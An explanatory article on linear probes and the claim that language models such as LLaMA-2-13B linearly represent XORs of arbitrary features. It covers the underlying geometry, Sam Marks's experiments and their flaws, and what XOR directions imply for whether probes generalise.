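# Linear probes and whether language models represent XORs of arbitrary features

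## Features, linear probes and the XOR function

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network, usually to find out whether that activity carries information about some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is true or has a positive tone. Probes take little time and compute to train, and they are among the most common tools of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. In January 2024, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks reported that probes on LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta, could detect two unrelated properties of a sentence and also their XOR, the property of having exactly one of the two, even though the model had no evident use for the XOR. If that holds for language models in general, a successful probe may be weaker evidence about a model than it seems.

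### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position it holds a list of numbers, the activation, which in LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 entries. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer researchers usually take the activation from the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the stream as a running sum. Leaving aside some rescaling, the activation h at layer ℓ is the token's initial embedding plus everything that the attention modules and the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) have added so far:

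h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over the layers k = 1, …, ℓ.

Attention modules bring in information from other token positions, while MLPs apply a nonlinear function to the activation at each position separately. Each component adds its output to what is already in the residual stream, so the activation at a sentence's full stop can contain information about the sentence's first word, grammar and meaning.

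"Feature" has more than one meaning in this literature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as a function of the input text alone, so a feature exists whether or not any model represents it. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a feature is a structure in the activations that predicts a concept and also has a causal effect on its expression. The puzzle about XORs requires the first definition, restricted to properties that are either true or false, such as "starts with Alice". The XOR of any two such properties can be defined without reference to a model, which leaves open whether a model's activations reflect it.

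The use of linear probes rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent features as directions in the space of activations. In the simplest version, the activation shifts by a fixed vector whenever the feature is true. Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, distinguish measuring a concept along such a direction with a probe from controlling the model's behaviour by intervening on it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list several counterexamples to the hypothesis, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. They argue that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, place in the model, definition of the feature and dataset. The directions do not have to be at right angles. A model can store more features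 than its activations have entries if the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition, but Garg and colleagues prove that reading many such features with linear probes takes more dimensions than storing them does.

### How researchers train and test a probe

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the entries of an activation h, written w·h, and answers "true" if the sum is greater than a threshold t and "false" otherwise. To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled texts without changing it, records the activation at a fixed layer and position (often the last token), and fits the weights w and threshold t to the labels, usually by logistic regression.

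The probe then has to predict the feature on texts that were not used to fit it. This test is needed because a linear classifier with thousands of weights can fit even random labels. *Constraining classifiers in molecular analysis* recounts the statistician Thomas Cover's proof that randomly labelled data is more likely to be linearly separable as the number of dimensions grows. With 5,120 entries per activation, a probe can fit any labelling of up to 5,121 examples, unless the points happen to line up in unusual ways. Perfect accuracy on a training set of that size is therefore no evidence that the probe has found the feature.

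In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a further check called the control task, which Barez and colleagues recommend as standard practice. The researcher trains a second probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the original probe's. Hewitt and Liang call this difference selectivity. High selectivity suggests that the original probe's accuracy comes from information in the activations rather than from an ability to learn any labels.

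### Decodable, salient, used

A feature is linearly decodable if a linear probe predicts it accurately on new inputs. Linear decodability means that the information is available, but researchers often infer two stronger claims that it does not support.

Salience is how much the activations vary along the feature's direction over a given dataset. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a high decoding score does not measure how much the information shapes the representation. Suppose one feature shifts the activation by 10 units along its direction, against random variation with a standard deviation of 1, while another shifts it by 0.5 units against a standard deviation of 0.05. For both features, the midpoint between examples with and without the feature is five standard deviations from each group's mean, so a probe makes practically no errors on either. Yet on balanced data the variance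 along the first direction is 400 times that along the second. Salience also depends on the dataset, so "is in English" has none in a collection of English texts but a good deal once Spanish texts are added.

Use is a causal matter. A model uses a feature if changing the activation along the feature's direction changes what the model goes on to compute. One test is amnesic probing, which deletes the part of the activation that lies along the probe's weights,

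h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

and lets the model carry on from h̃. If its performance drops, that is evidence of use. If nothing happens, as Barez and colleagues warn, the model may still hold the same information elsewhere. Activation patching works the other way round: the researcher copies the relevant part of the activation from one input into the processing of another and watches whether the output follows.

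Models do not always use the information that probes can decode, and they sometimes use information that probes decode poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the tokens covering the objects flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those tokens, but patching them no longer affected the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke activations down into finer components and found that removing those that both the probe and the model rely on flipped the output substantially more than removing an equal number that only the probe relies on. So a probe for an XOR could be perfectly accurate even if the model does not use the XOR.

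### Two features as a square

Suppose that an activation depends only on two features, a and b. When a is true, it adds a fixed vector u to the activation, and when b is true, it adds a fixed vector v. If u and v are equally long and at right angles, the four possible activations are the corners of a square. Neuroscientists draw the same picture for the responses of populations of neurons. In *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, the corners represent red and blue triangles and circles, with shape along one direction and colour along the other.

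| a | b | Corner (x, y) | Score x + y | a OR b | a AND b | a⊕b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | (0, 0) | 0 | false | false | false |
| true | false | (1, 0) | 1 | true | false | true |
| false | true | (0, 1) | 1 | true | false | true |
| true | true | (1, 1) | 2 | true | true | false |

A probe that adds the two coordinates computes OR with a threshold of 0.5 and AND with a threshold of 1.5, using the same direction for both. Any model in which a and b lie on such a square therefore also has their OR and AND in linearly decodable form, without any further computation.

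XOR is different because it is true at the middle score and false on both sides of it. Changing the weights does not help, because the centre of the square is halfway between the two corners where XOR is true and also halfway between the two where it is false. A linear score at a midpoint is the average of the scores at the ends, so if the probe were right at all four corners, the centre would have to score both above and below the threshold. A line can separate the true corners from the false ones for 14 of the 16 Boolean functions of a and b, and the exceptions are XOR and its negation.

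The result for AND implicitly assumes that the activations form tight clusters around the corners. Suppose that x and y are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, that a means x > 0.5 and that b means y > 0.5. A linear probe can decode each feature perfectly. But "a and b" is the upper right quarter of a filled square, and no straight line can separate it from the rest. The best rule of the form x + y > c, at c = 4/3, gets about 92% of cases right, against 75% for always answering "false". So being able to decode two features linearly guarantees the same for their AND only if each feature's activations cluster tightly around two values. When features are defined by a threshold on a continuous quantity, their AND may be only approximately decodable.

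*Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* describes the textbook way for a network to compute the XOR of a and b: one hidden unit detects "b and not a", another detects "a and not b", and an output unit takes the OR of the two. A linear probe has no hidden units. If it succeeds on the XOR of two features that entered the model as separate additive signals, the model's own nonlinear steps must already have done the nonlinear part of the computation, for whatever reason.

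Language models do not always represent the XOR of two features linearly. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes told black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but they told the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99% accuracy at the fourth layer. A stone is black if it belongs to the player to move and that player is black, or if neither is true. Colour is thus the negated XOR of "belongs to the player to move" and "the player to move is black". Assuming that the model also keeps track of whose turn it is, it represents both features, yet a linear probe could barely read their XOR, even though that XOR has an obvious meaning.

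### The interaction term

Real activations need not form a square, or even lie in a plane. Let μ₀₀, μ₁₀, μ₀₁ and μ₁₁ be the average activations for the four combinations, with the value of a first and that of b second. The separate effects are then u = μ₁₀ − μ₀₀ and v = μ₀₁ − μ₀₀, and the interaction term is whatever remains of the fourth mean after adding them up:

δ = μ₁₁ − μ₁₀ − μ₀₁ + μ₀₀, so that μ₁₁ = μ₀₀ + u + v + δ.

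δ measures how much the effect of a depends on whether b is true. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) splits a language model's last-token activations, for prompts with three variables, into an overall mean, the additive effects of each variable and the remaining interactions. For two true-or-false features, the same method gives an interaction of plus or minus δ/4 for each combination of their values.

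If δ = 0, the four means form a parallelogram, whose diagonals have the same midpoint. The argument about the centre of the square depends only on this property, so no linear probe can separate XOR here either.

If u and v are not parallel and δ points out of the plane they span, the four means are the corners of a tetrahedron. A probe can then give them any scores, because w·u, w·v and w·δ can be set independently. Measured from μ₀₀, the scores of the four means are 0, w·u, w·v and w·u + w·v + w·δ. Choosing w·u = 1, w·v = 1 and w·δ = −2 makes them 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is XOR. The same method yields every other pattern, so all 16 functions become separable, not only XOR.

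If δ lies in the plane, whether XOR is linearly separable depends on δ. With δ = 0.2u, the fourth mean moves slightly to one side, but the diagonals still cross, so XOR remains inseparable. With δ = −0.8(u + v), the two effects almost cancel when they occur together, and the fourth mean is 0.2u + 0.2v. The scores x + y are then 0, 1, 1 and 0.4, so a threshold of 0.7 separates XOR. But the fourth mean now lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, so AND is no longer separable. For any four points in a plane, at least one function and its negation can't be linearly separated.

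In a space with thousands of dimensions, a nonzero δ is very unlikely to lie exactly in the plane of u and v. In a real model, then, the geometry rarely rules out a linear probe for XOR, and the main question is whether δ is large enough compared with the scatter of individual activations around their means. On balanced data, the mean activation where XOR is true differs from the mean where it is false by exactly −δ/2. If δ is perpendicular to the plane and its length D is much smaller than the lengths of u and v, the best probe has a gap of about D/2 between the two classes, with its threshold D/4 from either side. If the scatter is the same in all directions, with a standard deviation of D/8, the probe is right about 97.7% of the time. A small gap also requires large weights. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy network in which an input feature and an XOR are both decodable,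 but the XOR requires larger weights.

### What accuracy to expect without an interaction

On balanced data, with a quarter of the examples at each corner, the baseline for an XOR probe should be 75% rather than 50%. A probe that computes OR reaches 75% because it agrees with XOR everywhere except where both features are true. With tight clusters and δ = 0, this is about the best any linear probe can do, so only accuracy clearly above 75% points to an interaction. A control task with random labels would not reveal the error of using a 50% baseline, since an OR probe has learned something real about the inputs, even though it hasn't learned their XOR.

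The shortcut is much harder to detect when the data are unbalanced. Suppose a and b are independent and each is true of 1% of texts. Of a million texts, about 980,100 will have neither feature, 19,800 exactly one and 100 both. The OR probe is wrong only on the 100 texts with both, so its accuracy on XOR is 99.99%. Even a probe that always outputs "false" reaches 98.02%. Most properties one might test are rare in ordinary text. Some pairs, such as "starts with Alice" and "starts with Bob", never occur together, so XOR and OR agree on every text and can't be tested separately.

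Experimenters therefore have to build datasets in which all four combinations are common, or report the accuracy for each combination separately. Testing only on texts with both features is not enough, because although the OR probe fails on all of them, a probe that always answers "false" would score perfectly.

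## The claim about arbitrary XORs and the experiments behind it

### How the claim arose

Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, set out to disprove the claim that language models represent the XORs of unrelated features, but ended up supporting it. The claim came from a forum discussion of a Google DeepMind paper about contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding a model's representation of truth without labels. CCS uses contrast pairs, which are two versions of a text that differ only in the answer attached, such as "true" and "false". The researcher subtracts the average activation of all the "true" versions from the activation of each "true" version, does the same for the "false" versions, and trains a probe on the results. The subtraction is meant to stop the probe from simply detecting which answer is present. When the DeepMind team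 added "banana" or "shed" to each text at random, CCS tracked the random word instead of the truth.

Marks could not see how a linear probe would do this. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the DeepMind paper, answered that the probe computes the XOR of "contains banana" and "contains true". He said that the subtraction removes the difference between "true" and "false" but leaves the XOR, because language models "really do encode the XOR linearly in the residual stream". He suggested that they do so because it is useful, since separate directions for a, b and a⊕b let later layers read any Boolean function of a and b linearly. He had also seen the XOR in activation plots that the team left out of the paper.

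Marks asked whether Shah meant this to hold for any two features, which Marks said would be shocking. Shah did not want to claim that. He replied that models are messy, and that using a third dimension for two features may sometimes not be worthwhile. He added that the XOR might be especially useful when a statement comes before a Yes or No, since whether the answer is right depends on both. He guessed that the same pattern would turn up elsewhere, but called this speculation. In a footnote to his post, Marks confirms that Shah did not expect the claim to hold for arbitrary features.

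The universal version is therefore Marks's own formulation, which he named "representation of arbitrary XORs", or RAX. In its strongest form, it holds that whenever a language model linearly represents a and b, it also linearly represents a⊕b, even if the model has no reason to compute the XOR. As an example, he imagines a model that represents "has positive sentiment" and "relates to soccer" in layer 5 and then computes their XOR in layer 6. Here, "linearly represents" means only that an accurate linear probe exists. Marks would normally also require the model to use the probe's direction, but he set that requirement aside for the post.

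The small Othello model described earlier seems to be a counterexample to the claim that models represent the XOR of every pair of features, since a linear probe could barely read the colour of the stones from the model's activations. But a weaker claim, that XORs of unrelated features are often decodable, would still matter to anyone who relies on probes. The experiments are mainly evidence about this weaker claim.

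### City statements with Alice and Bob

For the main test, Marks used LLaMA-2-13B and two datasets from earlier work with Max Tegmark on how models represent truth. One has 1,496 statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", some true and some false, and the other has the negation of each. He put "Alice:" in front of half of the plain statements and in front of their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then tracked three features: has_alice is true if the text starts with "Alice:", has_not is true if it contains the word "not", and label is true if the statement itself is true. For "Alice: The city of Turin is not in Italy", has_alice and has_not are true and label is false.

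Marks ran the model on each text and took the residual-stream activation at layer 14 over the final full stop, as he had in the earlier work. Every text ends with the same token, so its embedding carries no information about the three features. Any information about them in the activation must have come from earlier tokens through the attention modules. He trained the probes with ordinary logistic regression on 80% of the statements and tested them on the other 20%, about 600 statements.

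Marks found XOR probes with perfect or very nearly perfect accuracy in every case he checked, far above what a probe could reach without an interaction term. The 75% baseline for balanced data applies to the XOR of has_alice and has_not because each of their four combinations occurs 748 times. On 600 test statements, a score of 75% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so chance would not explain a score of almost 100%.

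The accuracy also indicates how large the interaction must be. Suppose a probe is right 99% of the time and the scatter around each mean is normally distributed. The threshold must then lie about 2.3 standard deviations from the average of each class. If δ is perpendicular to the plane of the two separate effects, that distance is a quarter of the length of δ, so δ must be about 9.3 times as long as the standard deviation of the scatter along its direction. δ could still be small compared with the effects of has_alice and has_not.

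### Which of the XORs are arbitrary

The experiment supports RAX only if the XOR it tests is not useful to the model. Marks therefore considered it important that has_alice⊕has_not has no natural meaning. This XOR is true of Alice's plain statements and Bob's negated ones, and grouping these together does not seem to help predict the next word.

He also decoded has_not⊕label, but this XOR is equivalent to whether the city is in the named country. In a plain statement, has_not is false, so the XOR is true exactly when the statement is true, which means that the city is in the country. In a negated statement, has_not is true, so the XOR is true exactly when the statement is false, which again means that the city is in the country. For example, the XOR is true for both "Turin is in Italy" and "Turin is not in Italy". A model that knows some geography can be expected to represent where the city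 is, so decoding this XOR is weak evidence that models represent XORs of arbitrary features.

In the comments, Shah later questioned even the has_alice⊕has_not example. He argued that it is hard to tell what is useful for predicting text, and that XOR with an indicator for "not" may be just what a model needs to capture the effect of negation. A model could then have learned to compute XORs between has_not and many other features, while using only some of those XORs. Marks found this sensible and pointed to another pair as the stronger example.

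That pair comes from a variant in which each text was a passage generated by LLaMA-13B, followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". The XOR of the features has_true and has_banana was again decodable with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. Neither word relates to the passage, and "banana" does not change the meaning of "true" the way "not" changes the meaning of a sentence. In a further variant, Marks moved "Alice" or "Bob" to the end of the city statements and took the activation over the name instead of the full stop. The result was the same, so decoding the XOR does not depend on using the full stop, where a model might collect information about the whole sentence.

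All of these features except label depend on whether a particular word is present. Marks thought that a deeper test would need features that a linear probe can clearly decode and that are not about single tokens. The pairs he tried are a small and rather special sample of the pairs that RAX covers.

### Subtracting the averages

In another version of the city experiment, Marks subtracted the average activation of the plain statements from each plain statement's activation, and did the same for the negated statements using their own average. The disagreement about CCS had started over the same kind of step. Linear probes could no longer decode has_not well, but they still had good accuracy on has_alice⊕has_not and has_not⊕label.

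The algebra shows why this is possible. Let s be +1 for Alice and −1 for Bob, and let t be +1 for negated statements and −1 for plain ones. The average activation for each combination can then take the form

μ(s, t) = m + sA + tB + stC,

where m is the overall mean, A and B are vectors for the separate effects, and C = δ/4 is the interaction. Half of the plain statements belong to Alice and half to Bob, so s averages to zero among them, and likewise among the negated statements. The average of each group is therefore m + tB. Subtracting it leaves

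sA + stC.

The subtraction removes the term that distinguished negated statements from plain ones. Both groups now have an average of zero, so a linear probe for has_not cannot separate them. But st is −1 when the XOR is true and +1 when it is false, so the average activations of those two classes are −C and +C, as far apart as before.

Centring by has_not cannot remove an interaction, and if there is none, C is zero and the XOR probe fails both before and after the subtraction. Shah is therefore right on the narrow question in the thread, since subtracting these averages can eliminate a feature and leave its XOR with another feature untouched. It also means that the XOR probe in the city experiment does not rely on the direction that separates the average negated statement from the average plain one.

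### Where the XOR lies among the activations

Marks used principal component analysis to see how salient each feature was. This method finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. The feature has_not lay roughly along the first principal component and has_alice along the third. Their XOR began to show only at about the sixth, and Marks plotted it on the seventh to tenth.

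One commenter noted that the two classes still seemed to overlap in that plot, and that separating them might take further components with even less variation. The direction the probe used may therefore account for less variation than the plot suggests. The sentences in this dataset are also nearly alike, so there are few other sources of variation. In ordinary text, the XOR direction would presumably rank much lower among the principal components.

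Marks also tested whether probes for label carried over from one group of statements to another. A probe trained on Alice's statements worked fine on Bob's, but one trained on plain statements transferred much less well to negated ones. A plain statement is true when the city is in the country, and a negated one is true when it isn't. Training on plain statements alone therefore can't separate truth from the geographical fact, and to the extent that a probe has picked up the geographical fact, it will be wrong about the negations. That fact is the XOR of truth and negation, so the poor transfer may come from an XOR with a meaning of its own. The good transfer from Alice to Bob is harder to reconcile with the idea that arbitrary XORs are as prominent as the features they combine.

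### The network with shuffled weights

One possible explanation is that XORs appear in any large nonlinear network, whatever it has learned. To test this, Marks made a "reset" version of LLaMA-2-13B by permuting the weights in each parameter along the last dimension. This destroys what the network learned in training but preserves many statistical properties of the weights, so he preferred it to drawing new weights from a standard distribution.

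Probes on the shuffled network could still decode has_alice and has_not. This is unsurprising because the token for "Alice" has the same embedding every time it appears, even if that embedding is scrambled. The probes could not decode label, which requires knowledge of geography. The probe for has_alice⊕has_not scored no higher than 75%, which a probe for OR would reach.

With no interaction (δ = 0), a probe may well score less than that. If the data is also perfectly balanced, the average activation is the same whether the XOR is true or false. The logistic loss is then lowest when all the weights are zero, so logistic regression will not learn the OR solution. In a real sample, small imbalances and noise determine what it learns.

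The control makes it unlikely that the architecture alone produces the XOR in the trained model. The XOR could still be a side effect of what the model learned, and one commenter objected that a random network shouldn't be expected to have the general-purpose representations that training produces. Another commenter, Fabien Roger, found that XORs did become decodable in small random networks when the input features were highly redundant. The shuffled network may also contain an interaction too weak for a probe to find with about 2,400 training examples.

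### Problems with the data split

With 5,120 weights, a probe can fit almost any labelling of those 2,400 examples, so the results depend entirely on the test set. Commenters noticed that some of the test scores, including some from the shuffled network, were below 50%. If the test set were an independent sample from the same source as the training set, a probe that learned nothing should score around 50%, with small deviations either way.

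Marks traced this to how he had split the data. The training and test statements came from one fixed collection in which, for example, half of the statements about India are true. If the training set has more true statements about India than false ones, the test set must have more false ones. A probe that learns the pattern in the training set will then be systematically wrong on the test set.

Each plain statement is paired with its negation, so if Marks split the two sets independently, the partner of a test statement was in the training set four times out of five. A probe with thousands of weights can learn details specific to one city and country, and it will then tend to give the test statement the same label as its partner. This can raise or lower the test score, depending on the feature.

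| Feature | Values for a statement and its negation | Likely effect on the test score |
|---|---|---|
| has_alice | same | raises it |
| has_not | opposite | lowers it |
| label | opposite | lowers it |
| has_alice⊕has_not | opposite | lowers it |
| has_alice⊕label | opposite | lowers it |
| has_not⊕label | same | raises it |

The flaw lowers the score for has_alice⊕has_not, the most important XOR in this experiment. The trained model's nearly perfect accuracy is therefore not a product of the split, and may even understate how clearly the XOR is present. The control is less convincing, however, because the same bias would also have lowered the shuffled network's score and could have hidden a weak signal there. For has_not⊕label, the flaw could have inflated the result. Keeping each statement and its negation on the same side of the split would remove the effect of the pairs, but not the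 smaller effect of balanced groups such as the statements about India. A commenter suggested drawing both sets with replacement, which removes the systematic reversal but lets some statements appear in both.

Marks responded to Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and a user called abhatt349 with a larger experiment. Each of its 10,000 inputs was text generated by LLaMA-13B, followed by either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, then "true" or "false", then "banana" or "shed". He presented it mainly as a check that the strange scores below 50% would not occur with a larger dataset.

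Overfitting is still a risk with more data. With an 80/20 split, this experiment has 8,000 training examples, more than the number of entries in an activation. But by Cover's counting argument, a linear classifier can separate almost all random labellings of points in general position until there are about twice as many points as weights, or about 10,000 points here, so training accuracy would still be worthless as evidence. The new dataset does provide a larger test set, and it has no pairs of near-identical sentences on opposite sides of the split.

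Marks said the model had done surprisingly badly on has_true, and attributed this to "true" or "false" appearing one token before the activation he used. He seems to have meant the shuffled network. If so, the rerun barely tests RAX on has_true⊕has_banana in that network, because RAX only makes a prediction when both features are decodable.

### Attempts on other models

Others who tried the experiment got weaker results. One set came from Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI built to study how language models change during training. A commenter, Hoagy, had predicted that probes would beat 50% on XORs even in small models. The reply was that in Pythia-70m, the smallest Pythia model, XOR probes beat the 75% baseline only at the last layer and at training step 16,000.

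The reply probably came from a project by Clément Dumas, whom Marks thanks in his post. Dumas, under the name Butanium, keeps a modified copy of Marks's *geometry of truth* code. His copy adds support for saved versions of the Pythia models so that RAX can be tracked during training.

Step 16,000 is fairly early in training. *Pythia* describes a full run as 143,000 steps and about 300 billion tokens, so the model had completed 11% of its training, or roughly 34 billion tokens. If the probes stayed above 75% from then on, the XOR emerged during training, which would fit the failure of the shuffled network. If they passed 75% only at that step, chance is a plausible explanation. *Pythia* lists 154 saved versions of each model, and testing many of them at several layers will produce a few scores above the baseline even if there is no interaction.

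The other attempt used a model internal to the commenter's organisation. The commenter took 100,000 Amazon reviews, put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of them as Marks had done, and tried to decode the XOR of has_alice and positive sentiment. Probes scored above 90% on each feature separately, but at most 75% on the XOR, depending on the layer. The commenter had low confidence in the result and said the setting was not exactly comparable.

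The probe does no better than OR, but this isn't necessarily a failure, because the 75% ceiling assumes that a probe can decode both features perfectly. Suppose that it can do so for has_alice but gets sentiment right only 90% of the time. Among Bob's reviews, the XOR is the same as positive sentiment, so a probe can get about 90% of them right. Among Alice's reviews, the XOR is the same as negative sentiment. Without an interaction between the features, the probe can't reverse how it uses sentiment for these reviews, so it gets at most 50% of them right. The ceiling for balanced data is then the average of the two, 70%.

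A score of 75% could therefore reflect a weak interaction. Checking this would require the accuracy for each of the four combinations. An OR probe does well on three and fails badly on the fourth, whereas a weak but real XOR signal should produce similar error rates on all four. Either way, 75% is far below the nearly perfect scores on LLaMA-2-13B.

The difference may come from the models or the texts. Amazon reviews vary in length, subject and style, while the city statements all follow one template. Another commenter suspected that the original result depends on short, simple and uniform passages, in which the model has little else to represent. The variant with generated text before "true" and "banana" is some evidence against this, but its two relevant words were always next to each other at the end. Nobody in the discussion reported testing LLaMA-2-13B on long, varied texts with a feature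 such as sentiment, although Marks offered to try the Amazon reviews with his own code.

The Pythia models would also allow a more systematic study. They come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all sizes trained on the same version of the dataset were given the data in the same order. A researcher could follow one XOR across sizes and training steps to test whether it becomes easier to decode as models grow. The single result for the smallest model does not show such a trend.

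These experiments used LLaMA-2-13B and the Pythia models, which date from 2023. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the Alice-and-not experiment on a language model from 2025 or 2026. Marks made his code and datasets public, and the experiment needs only a few thousand short texts and access to a model's activations, so a recent, openly available model would be enough to repeat it.

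## Whether XOR directions stop probes from generalising

Marks found RAX, the claim that models linearly represent arbitrary XORs, hard to believe partly because it seemed to imply that a linear probe should fail as soon as new texts differ from its training texts in any systematic way. In practice, probes often work on somewhat different texts, and their accuracy tends to fall gradually as the difference grows. So either RAX or some other assumption in the argument must be wrong.

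### The argument step by step

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for feature a, "has positive sentiment", using only film reviews. Feature b, "is about a product", is false for every training text, so a⊕b always has the same value as a and the labels fit both equally well. On product reviews, b is true and a⊕b is the opposite of a, so a probe that had learned a⊕b instead of a would always be wrong.

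Logistic regression fits a single direction, using anything that helps to separate the classes. Marks assumes that the directions for a, b and a⊕b are at right angles, and that the activations vary equally along all three. Logistic regression then learns an equal mixture of the directions for a and a⊕b. Where b is true, the two contributions cancel, and the probe does no better than chance. Marks also presents a simpler argument, which predicts 50% accuracy by averaging 100% and 0%. He rejects it because it assumes that the probe uses only one of the two features.

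Real models represent far more than two features, which by this argument makes the problem worse, because a change in any one of them would be enough to make the probe fail. Marks had evidence for RAX, evidence that probes generalise, and an argument that the two are incompatible.

### A worked model

A small model shows how much depends on the two assumptions. Let a and b be +1 when true and −1 when false, so that their product ab is −1 when the XOR is true. Suppose that the activation is

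x = αa·v_a + βb·v_b + γab·v_x + noise,

where v_a, v_b and v_x are vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. On balanced data, the three features contribute variances of α², β² and γ², which measure their salience. The term with γ is the interaction, and γ is a quarter of the length of δ.

In training, b is always −1, so

x = αa·v_a − β·v_b − γa·v_x + noise.

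The second term is the same for every text, while the first and third both change with a. When the noise is equal in all directions, the best linear probe points from one class average to the other:

w = α·v_a − γ·v_x.

Given enough data, logistic regression approaches this direction. Without noise, the probe's score w·x is a(α² + γ²) in training. When b changes to +1, the third term changes sign and the score becomes a(α² − γ²). The noise in the score has a standard deviation of √(α² + γ²) in both cases. For α = 2, the accuracies are as follows.

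| γ | Accuracy where b is false, as in training | Accuracy where b is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| 1 | 98.7% | 91.0% |
| 1.5 | 99.4% | 75.8% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 50.0% |
| 3 | above 99.9% | 8.3% |

The row where γ equals α gives Marks's prediction of 50%. If the XOR is more salient than the feature, the probe does worse than chance. The two columns also move in opposite directions, because the interaction helps to classify texts in which b is false. A test set from the same source as the training set will therefore not reveal this failure, and a researcher who picks the probe with the best test score may pick the one that transfers worst.

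### Whether greater salience rescues the probe

Marks and Shah both thought that basic features are more salient than XORs. Marks said this would reduce the problem without eliminating it. Shah suggested two ways it might do more. If the direction for a is twice as salient, logistic regression might learn only that direction, or one extremely close to it, though he guessed this was not the explanation. Alternatively, the probe might learn a mixture but still classify every text correctly when b changes, with slightly less confidence.

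The worked model supports Shah's doubts about the first possibility. With α = 2 and γ = 1, the probe gives v_x half as much weight as v_a, which is far from ignoring it. The model fits the second possibility better. When b changes, the score shrinks by 40%, from 5 to 3, which is more than "slightly less confidence". But the score keeps the right sign, so the effect on accuracy depends on the noise. Where b is true, accuracy is 91% with a noise level of 1 and 99.6% with a noise level of 0.5.

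This also resolves the apparent conflict in Marks's results, in which XORs were almost perfectly decodable and a truth probe still transferred from Alice's statements to Bob's. An XOR can be easy to decode and still barely reduce how well a probe generalises. For an XOR probe to be 99% accurate, γ has to be about 2.3 times the noise. If α is twice γ, a probe for a trained only on texts where b is false will be right about 99.9% of the time on texts where b is true.

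Salience is not always enough, however, because the noise may differ between directions. A probe with no penalty on large weights gives each direction a weight equal to its signal divided by the variance of its noise. If α = 2 with a noise level of 1, and γ = 0.2 with a noise level of 0.1, the XOR has only a hundredth of the variance of a but is just as easy to decode. The best probe for the training data is then 2·v_a − 20·v_x. Its two parts cancel exactly where b is true, so accuracy there is 50%.

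A strong penalty on the squared weights, a common form of regularisation, prevents this. It pushes the probe towards the plain difference between the class averages, 2·v_a − 0.2·v_x, which is right 97.6% of the time where b is true and lowers training accuracy by only about two percentage points. *Compressed Computation* makes a similar argument in reply to Marks. In its toy network, the weights needed to read an XOR add up to twice as much as those for one of the inputs, so the usual penalties favour the input. For some settings of the network, penalising the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares can reverse this preference.

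Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) make the same observation about large weights in their work on vision models, *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* They trained a simulated network together with a linear readout of two underlying variables, once with a strong penalty on large weights and once without. The readout was perfect both times, but the two variables linearly accounted for 99% of the variance in the network's features with the penalty and 78% without it. The worked model shows that transfer can depend on this share.

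### Many small interactions

The table gives the effect of a single feature b, but a narrow training set holds many features constant. Suppose there are 100 of them, each with an interaction of γ = 0.2 along its own direction, with α = 2 and noise of 1 as before. A probe that used only one of these interaction directions would detect the corresponding XOR with 58% accuracy, so none of the XORs would look linearly represented.

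Yet together they contribute as much to the score in training as a does, since 100 × 0.2² = 4. Given enough texts to estimate all the weights, the probe will be 99.8% accurate in training. If 10 of the 100 features then change, accuracy falls only to 99.5%. If 50 change, it falls to about 92%, and if all 100 change, it falls to 50%.

This gradual decline is closer to what researchers usually see than the sudden collapse in Marks's argument. It also doesn't depend on RAX, because the harm comes from interactions that are individually too weak to count as evidence for RAX. But the same decline could have other causes, so observing it is no evidence that XORs are responsible.

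### A new kind of failure or an old one

Before this result, Marks mainly worried about features that correlate with the label. For example, China has unusually many big cities, so he had to make sure a truth probe couldn't use "mentions China" as a sign that a statement about a city was true. A feature like "relates to geography" seemed harmless, because it is true of every sentence in the dataset and so cannot correlate with the label. If RAX is true, such a feature can still affect the probe through its XOR with truth. Marks called this a qualitatively new reason for probes to fail.

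Shah disagreed. He pointed to a paper he had co-written on goal misgeneralisation, which occurs when an AI system learns a goal that fits its training but is wrong in new situations. In one example, Monster Gridworld, an agent is almost always surrounded by monsters during training and learns to value picking up shields. The test has no monsters, so a feature that hardly varied in training has changed, and valuing shields is no longer the right goal. This failure can be explained without any claim about XORs.

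Marks thought that ordinary spurious correlation explained this case, since picking up shields correlates with a high score while monsters are around. He predicted that the agent would stop collecting shields if training made them useless but kept the monsters. He argued that XORs can make a probe fail even without such a correlation. In a footnote, he allowed that a and a⊕b could also be called spuriously correlated in training, so he restated his point to say that a probe can fail even when no basic features are spuriously correlated with each other. Shah replied that this was exactly how he would describe the problem, and that he didn't see why Marks drew a sharp distinction.

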